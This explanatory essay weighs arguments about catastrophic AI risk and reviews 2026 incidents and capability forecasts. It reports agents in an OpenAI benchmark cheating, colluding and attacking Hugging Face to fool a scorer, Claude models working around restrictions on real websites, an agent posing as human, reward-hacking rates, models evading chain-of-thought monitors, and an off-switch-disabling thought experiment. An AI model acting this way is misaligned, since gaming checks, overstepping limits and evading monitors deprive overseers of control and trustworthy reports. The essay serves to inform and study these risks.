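Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that evolution had no engineers to pause it, inspect the results and devise clever tests. AI companies have such engineers, and must also satisfy customers and the law. This is a real difference, but tests are less informative when a system can detect that it is being tested, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models frequently can.

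Kraus also thinks that each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, much as tests on Earth can't show that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus answers that they never explain why there should be such a sharp break between the two, and that if abilities grow gradually, lessons from one generation should still be useful for the next.

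A different objection is that a superintelligence need not have goals of its own. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* describes intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, which people can use without building an independent entity with ambitions. The Argument likewise says the book assumes, without arguing for it, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. Building very capable AI without goals of its own may be the safest way to use it, but commercial incentives work against this. Tarsney expects people to choose to build agents because software that carries out complex plans can replace human labour.

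Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that training gives developers only loose control over what goals a system pursues. Their conclusion that the result would almost surely be lethal is much less well supported. A model that flatters people too much has a flawed goal, but that goal is still quite different from one that leaves no room for people. Their argument depends on small training errors becoming fatal once a system is powerful enough, which comparisons with squirrels can't establish.

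### Whether a machine would want to dominate

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think this fear projects human nature onto machines. Pinker argues that intelligence is a means of reaching goals, not a source of them. In his view, evolution gave people the wish to dominate, and people can build machines without it. LeCun adds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless its designers build one in.

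Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's. If intelligence doesn't come with goals, it comes with neither ambition nor benevolence. Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because it can't play chess when it is off, not because it wants to dominate anyone. Pinker and LeCun therefore have a good answer to the fear of resentful machines found in science fiction, but a weaker one to Omohundro's argument. The robot would make the same calculation whether or not it was conscious.

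Pinker also doubts that a system could be smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system could understand what its makers meant and still follow the objective they actually gave it. People, for example, know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

LeCun more constructively suggests building AI with guardrails that it cannot override. The theory does not rule this out. Tarsney accepts that an agent could have an aversion to seeking power strong enough to outweigh the benefits. Experts are divided on the engineering question of whether developers can reliably instil such an aversion. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

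### Intelligence and power

An AI that had reasons to seek power would still have to get it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that humans owe their power to tools rather than to raw intelligence, and that AI is itself a tool that people can keep under control. They would give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI even without aligning it, and that controlling it does not look especially hard.

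The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter could reply that their measure averages performance over many environments, and in most of them Stalin would have had no Communist Party to command. But Patel is right that power in the real world comes largely from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate, so highly intelligent people, such as physicists, do not necessarily have much of it.

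In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) used a simulation to test the value of withholding permissions. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished its discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required slow authorisation, it was 2.8 times as fast, because both agents had to wait for the same approvals.

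Withholding power from a superintelligence works only while the barriers hold, and it might get around them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself over the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. Current AI agents have already broken out of test environments. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a newer paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). The prediction may still hold, because it covers only persuasion against people's own interests and the paper's title is broader, but it looks less likely to hold than it did.

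People may also willingly give AI power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes five kinds: economic power, formal authority, physical force, influence over knowledge, and influence over public narratives. It finds AI's power most obvious today in the last two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI may gradually take over more political and economic responsibilities until humanity loses control. For this to happen, each company or ministry would only have to find that AI made better decisions than its staff. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means.

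Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone does not confer power, and that people have many chances to refuse to give AI power. Institutions adopt technology slowly, which gives people more chances. But this safeguard depends on people continuing to refuse even when giving AI power would be profitable.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

It is also possible that no single AI will become dominant. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which markets will keep any one system from taking control of the future. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, yet puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at about zero. Kraus considers a more cautious version of this argument, in which billions of other capable agents may stand in a superintelligence's way by the time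 anyone builds one.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that sufficiently intelligent AIs would collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children with a treasure chest governing a city of sociopaths. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight among themselves, and can reward anyone who reports a plot. But this lasts only until the sociopaths realise they can take the chest for themselves.

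The analogy assumes that every AI in the city is a sociopath. If some of them are on the children's side, they may report plots for reasons other than treasure, and Kraus notes that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Tarsney finds that power-seeking is harder to predict when no one can hope for near-absolute power, which also favours the optimists. But copies of one model would probably share any flawed goal, so they would make poor rivals for one another.

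Competition between AIs also gives people limited protection. It can stop one AI from dominating the others without keeping humans in charge, just as rivalry between the European empires did nothing for gorillas. Rendall and colleagues add that systems that put power first are likely to gain influence at the expense of those that don't, so competition could favour the power-seeking it is supposed to restrain.

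### Whether thought can outrun experiments

Many stories of AI takeover involve new weapons or microscopic factories, and nobody can invent these by thought alone. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, tries to put a ceiling on how much intelligence can help. In his model, an agent of intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

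β + (1 − β) × *r*

When only 1% of ideas are good (*r* = 1%), a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds in about 90% of its tests and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) in about 11%, so the superintelligent agent is roughly 8 times as fast. This advantage rises toward a limit of 9 times as good ideas become rarer. The length of each test matters more. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software.

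The ceiling follows partly from Luuk's assumption that agents differ only in which idea they test next. A brilliant scientist might also design a quicker experiment, run many at once, or find the answer in existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do all this and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the speed-up could be very large but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than humans.

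The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could use new technology to take over within days. It offers less protection against an AI that uses existing technology. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in digital domains, and that a catastrophe could come quickly if a dangerous system is already behind a weak barrier. A patient AI could also wait for its experiments to finish, though people would then have longer to notice.

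### People in command of superior AI

Even superior AI that did exactly what it was told could be dangerous if a few people commanded it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decisions could strengthen whoever controls the systems. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions that such tools could make a dictatorship permanent.

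Patel's account of power makes this more worrying. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and informers, and any of them may refuse an order. If AI can do their work, the dictator needs much less cooperation, and one of the oldest checks on tyranny weakens. Aligning AI with its users' intentions would not help, because a would-be dictator wants an obedient system.

Concentrated control does not automatically lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. It also warns against assuming that spreading the technology widely is safe, because powerful abilities then become harder to monitor. Measures against one danger can increase another. For example, keeping the strongest models inside a few well-guarded companies makes them harder for terrorists to steal, but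 it also gives those companies more power.

An AI would also need less capability to help a small group take over than to take over by itself. It would only have to give the group a large enough advantage over everyone else, whereas an AI acting alone would have to outwit the governments and companies that tried to stop it.

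## In what sense today's systems are dangerous

No known AI system in late 2026 could outwit the governments and companies that would try to stop it from taking power. People who say AI is dangerous now because it may soon be more intelligent than humans are worried about future systems. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" and add that the worry is about "forthcoming advances in AI". They were working on the problem long before ChatGPT existed, and they regard chatbots as a "pit stop" on the way to the superintelligence that companies are trying to build. They don't know whether superintelligence is close or a decade away.

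A current system can still be dangerous in three ways. It can do serious harm with the abilities it already has. Its behaviour can indicate that stronger systems built by the same methods will behave badly. And people can use it to build those stronger systems.

Only the harm that AI already does is independent of whether AI ever surpasses humans. A wave of AI-assisted burglary, for example, would be a serious problem even if AI never improved again. A system can also serve as a warning or a research tool while it is less capable than its makers, but in both cases the danger lies mainly in its successors. The extreme outcomes that Soares and Yudkowsky fear require those successors to surpass people. Evidence of one of these dangers is therefore not automatically evidence of another.

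### Cyberattacks

The clearest present harm is hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers connect a model to software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences. The model plans an intrusion, runs ordinary hacking tools, reads the results and tries again.

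The FBI then warned on 5 December of cyberattack campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. It called them "SI-enabled", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

Officials are less certain about AI's part in particular attacks. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China of using an AI tool to breach an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the link, and China denies it. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the department that pays benefits and pensions.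 Payments continued as normal. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government has not identified the tools and that Burnham's statement is not a forensic finding.

AI helps attackers because it is fast, cheap and exhaustive, and it can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC does not think AI is more skilled than human hackers. It found that the attacks all exploited old weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal could not already get. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

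The NCSC also attributes the rise largely to cheap open models, which anyone can download, and to illegally resold access to commercial ones. Halting the development of stronger models would therefore leave this danger in place. Better security would do more, since the agency believes standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

It is hard to tell how large the rise is because the NCSC's last reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the increase. In that year it received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. AI helps defenders too. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, still expects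 attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are immature.

One recent discovery in this field does seem to depend on AI outdoing human experts. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods and see no immediate threat to the public. But a criminal who could repeat the discovery would have a capability that ordinary attackers lack, and good passwords would not protect the victims.

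### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents misbehaving on their own began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in.

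Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to contact one another. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

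The investigators concluded that hundreds of agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had found a cheat that worked on every task within about four hours. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

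Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway. At least one declined and described the attack as malicious, according to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Nobody had told them to cooperate, which weakens the hope that many copies of a model will keep one another in check.

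In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with their own records mainly to fool the scorer. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from the report. The scope excluded the company's safeguards and the later compromise of its infrastructure. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. Despite these limits, their central finding about motive is credible, because it comes from the reasoning of the agents under investigation and from messages those agents had no apparent reason to write for a human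 audience.

### Whether ordinary faults explain the incidents

Such incidents have a mundane explanation. The agents were trying to get high test scores, the usual safeguards were off, and someone had misconfigured the computers.

This explanation fits the cases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July fairly well. The company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore concludes that the cause was not "a model deciding to break out". The tests also ran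 without the monitoring that Anthropic uses for released products, although Anthropic notes that the models had received their normal safety training.

It doesn't fit what happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The Indian Express reports that, in the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. The attempt failed and AISI stopped the test. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program rather than people.

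Bad set-up also does not explain most of what Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both evaluations and the company's own use. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it ended up as spam. Too much intelligence was not the cause of that incident. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

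Missing safeguards explain why agents were able to do harm, but not why they tried. The distinction matters less for today's models, since companies can add barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. The distinction matters more for a system that is better than its makers at finding gaps in barriers.

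The point about test scores is correct but only partly reassuring. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this kind of behaviour, in which an agent does harm as a step towards an unremarkable goal. Some evidence also suggests that a model that learns to cheat can begin to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an experimental model trained in real programming environments learned to cheat there, and then also hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. But this model was not a product, and nobody has established that the same thing happened in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the open questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour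 and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

The incidents are strong evidence that developers cannot yet rely on agents to stop when a task becomes impossible or a rule blocks it, but weak evidence that AI will seek lasting power, because passing a benchmark is a very limited goal. One of the METR investigators is more pessimistic in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly the last that people will get.

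### Whether newer models behave better

On several measures, the newest models are among the best behaved, which we would not expect if misbehaviour grew steadily with intelligence. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task it is meant to verify. The test put agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rates, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest. The last column shows what each rate would imply for an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat.

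| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. It says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control of them (Gray Swan, 2026).

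The spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, and that a very capable model can cheat much less than a weaker one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also conceded that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

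A model may misbehave less in a test only because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut the rate at which one model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers warned that part of the improvement might come from the model noticing that it was being evaluated. At the time, OpenAI called seriously harmful scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else, "a future risk category". It expected the potential for harm to grow as agents took on longer tasks with real consequences.

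### Whether people can still see what the models are doing

Researchers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it produces before it acts or answers, to tell whether it behaves well in general or only when tested. A second AI model often monitors this text and the first model's actions in real time and flags anything that looks wrong.

Monitoring AI systems is becoming less dependable. The UK's AISI reported test results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finding that newer models more often solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues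 (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The models escaped because researchers asked them to, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination. It is still worrying when considered together with the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues could work out why 700 agents joined an attack because the agents had written down their reasons. If a similar group of agents did most of its reasoning without writing it down, investigators would see the attack but might have to guess at the motive.

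The evidence on monitoring a model's chain of thought connects most directly to greater intelligence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, could increase their control over its contents. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder "as we scale toward more intelligent systems". Even if cheating rates keep falling, people may become less able to check why.

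### Tools for building stronger systems

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out. A model can speed up this work without surpassing human researchers, for example by writing routine code, monitoring training runs overnight or testing hundreds of small variations. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

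The July incident suggests a further risk. AI agents increasingly write and run the tests that companies use to judge their models. An agent that games a benchmark could mislead its developers about whether the next model is safe, even if it had no plan to do so. A subtle error of this kind would be harder to notice than an attack on another company.

Most discussion of AI as a research tool concerns an intelligence explosion, in which each round of self-improvement comes faster than the last. In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that this may be the wrong debate. He thinks an explosion will happen if it is possible, because only a complete halt to AI progress would prevent it, and he considers a halt unachievable. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks human safety researchers could not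 keep up once it began.

Smith also doubts that an explosion would be clearly more dangerous than current progress. In about three years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects that, at the present rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Smith is right that the danger from stronger successors does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A system that surpasses people after ten years of steady work is no easier to control, once it exists, than one that arrives in six months. But this weakens his case that slowing down would achieve little. If steady progress is dangerous too, extra years are worth having, and he accepts that a slower pace might let safety research catch up when progress is steady.

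Faster AI development also leaves people less time to learn from incidents. METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident like the one in July could take weeks or months. In 2026 that was quick enough to inform the training of later models. During an intelligence explosion, a company might build several new generations of models before the investigation ended.

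## Forecasts drawn from past progress

Nobody can measure how far AI is from surpassing people, so forecasters extrapolate from how fast it has improved. The trend they use most comes from METR, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours. They had skilled professionals do most of the tasks, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length.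 AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. From these figures, β is about 1, which would give the model a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

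A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, so the agent's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

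*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025 by Lee's figures, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

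Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seems to have been faster lately. Using a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Many forecasters now assume a doubling time of about four months.

### Extending the trend

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after *m* months it is

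H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

and the time it takes to reach a given horizon H is D × log₂(H/H₀).

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as their target horizon. New employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as they do. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Reaching 167 hours would take a 42-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until early 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 38 months, until the middle of 2029.

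The original study did the same for the 50% horizon and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. In a forecast starting from o1's horizon, halving that horizon delayed the one-month mark by only about 0.6 years, because one doubling makes up the difference, while halving the growth rate delayed it by 4.8 years. The forecast date therefore depends much more on the growth rate than on the estimate of what AI can do today. Growth could slow if chips, power or data run short, and it could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

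### How much the trend can bear

The newest points on METR's graph are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so an upper limit was hard to find. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

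The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. Raising the bar to 80% cut the horizon in the original data to roughly a quarter to a fifth of its length, but the horizon still doubled at almost exactly the same rate. Many jobs demand 99% reliability, though, and nobody has good data at that level. The objection that the graph covers only software is stronger. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

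Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the graph because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. A biased sample does not by itself undermine the trend, since the doubling time would be the same if every recorded time were twice as long as it should be. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered success by roughly 8%. Agents were improving just as fast on the messier tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least up to the level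 of messiness tested.

METR released an updated graph in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are relevant to whether AI can replace researchers, who have to decide which questions are worth an experiment.

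### Naam's comparison with real work

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark projections with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about how AI performed on their internal research work. The 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully 80% of the time, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for attempts that fail because a researcher gives ambiguous instructions or a tool breaks.

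Naam compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point gain in ECI, so a model's score can be used to roughly estimate its horizon. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Starting from 16 minutes instead of four hours, the path to a working month takes 9.3 doublings instead of 5.4.

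| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (METR's tasks, early 2026) | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, October 2026) | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

Counting from October 2026, the second row gives a date of late 2029 or early 2032. That would still be soon, and an AI that could do a month of real work at OpenAI would be much more useful than one that could do a month of tidy test problems.

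Part of the gap probably comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested five real tasks from METR's own software work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time an expert insider would need, a contractor might need between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to roughly twofold to sevenfold. Naam, however, puts this effect at no more than about tenfold.

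An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. If 15% of attempts fail because of bad instructions or broken tools, the model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This would cut the 80% horizon on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve from 15 minutes to about four. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such failures, but a small error in it could change the answer considerably.

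Naam's evidence about growth is more important, because the forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. He reports that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, so the gap between the two was widening. If real horizons doubled only once a year, 9.3 doublings would take more than nine years. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling at the recent pace, which is too short to establish a slower trend. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam still has a good case against reading benchmark horizons as a description of real work.

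### One group's changes of mind

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start". The group's forecast dates have moved several times since, mostly because of factors it added to the straight-line projection.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company during 2027 and then speeds up AI research. Several newspapers later treated 2027 as a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggests reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's more aggressive forecasts, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was already 2028. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. For example, if the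 chance is 20% for 2027 and 10% for each of the next three years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance does not reach 50% until the end of 2030.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, extended METR's trend until AI could do all of a company's programming. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon this would take on METR's tasks was six weeks of work, and Lifland's was ten years. They also gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, on the theory that an AI able to plan for a month needs to learn little more to plan for two.

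Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Starting from 15 minutes, an AI would reach Lifland's ten years after about 37 months, compared with 73 months if the doubling time stayed constant. It is reasonable to expect some such acceleration, since an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, but nobody knows when the acceleration would begin. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that, in the group's later forecasting model, changing this assumption could move the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049.

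The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates have moved. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Milestone | When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
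| Automated coder | Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Before November 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

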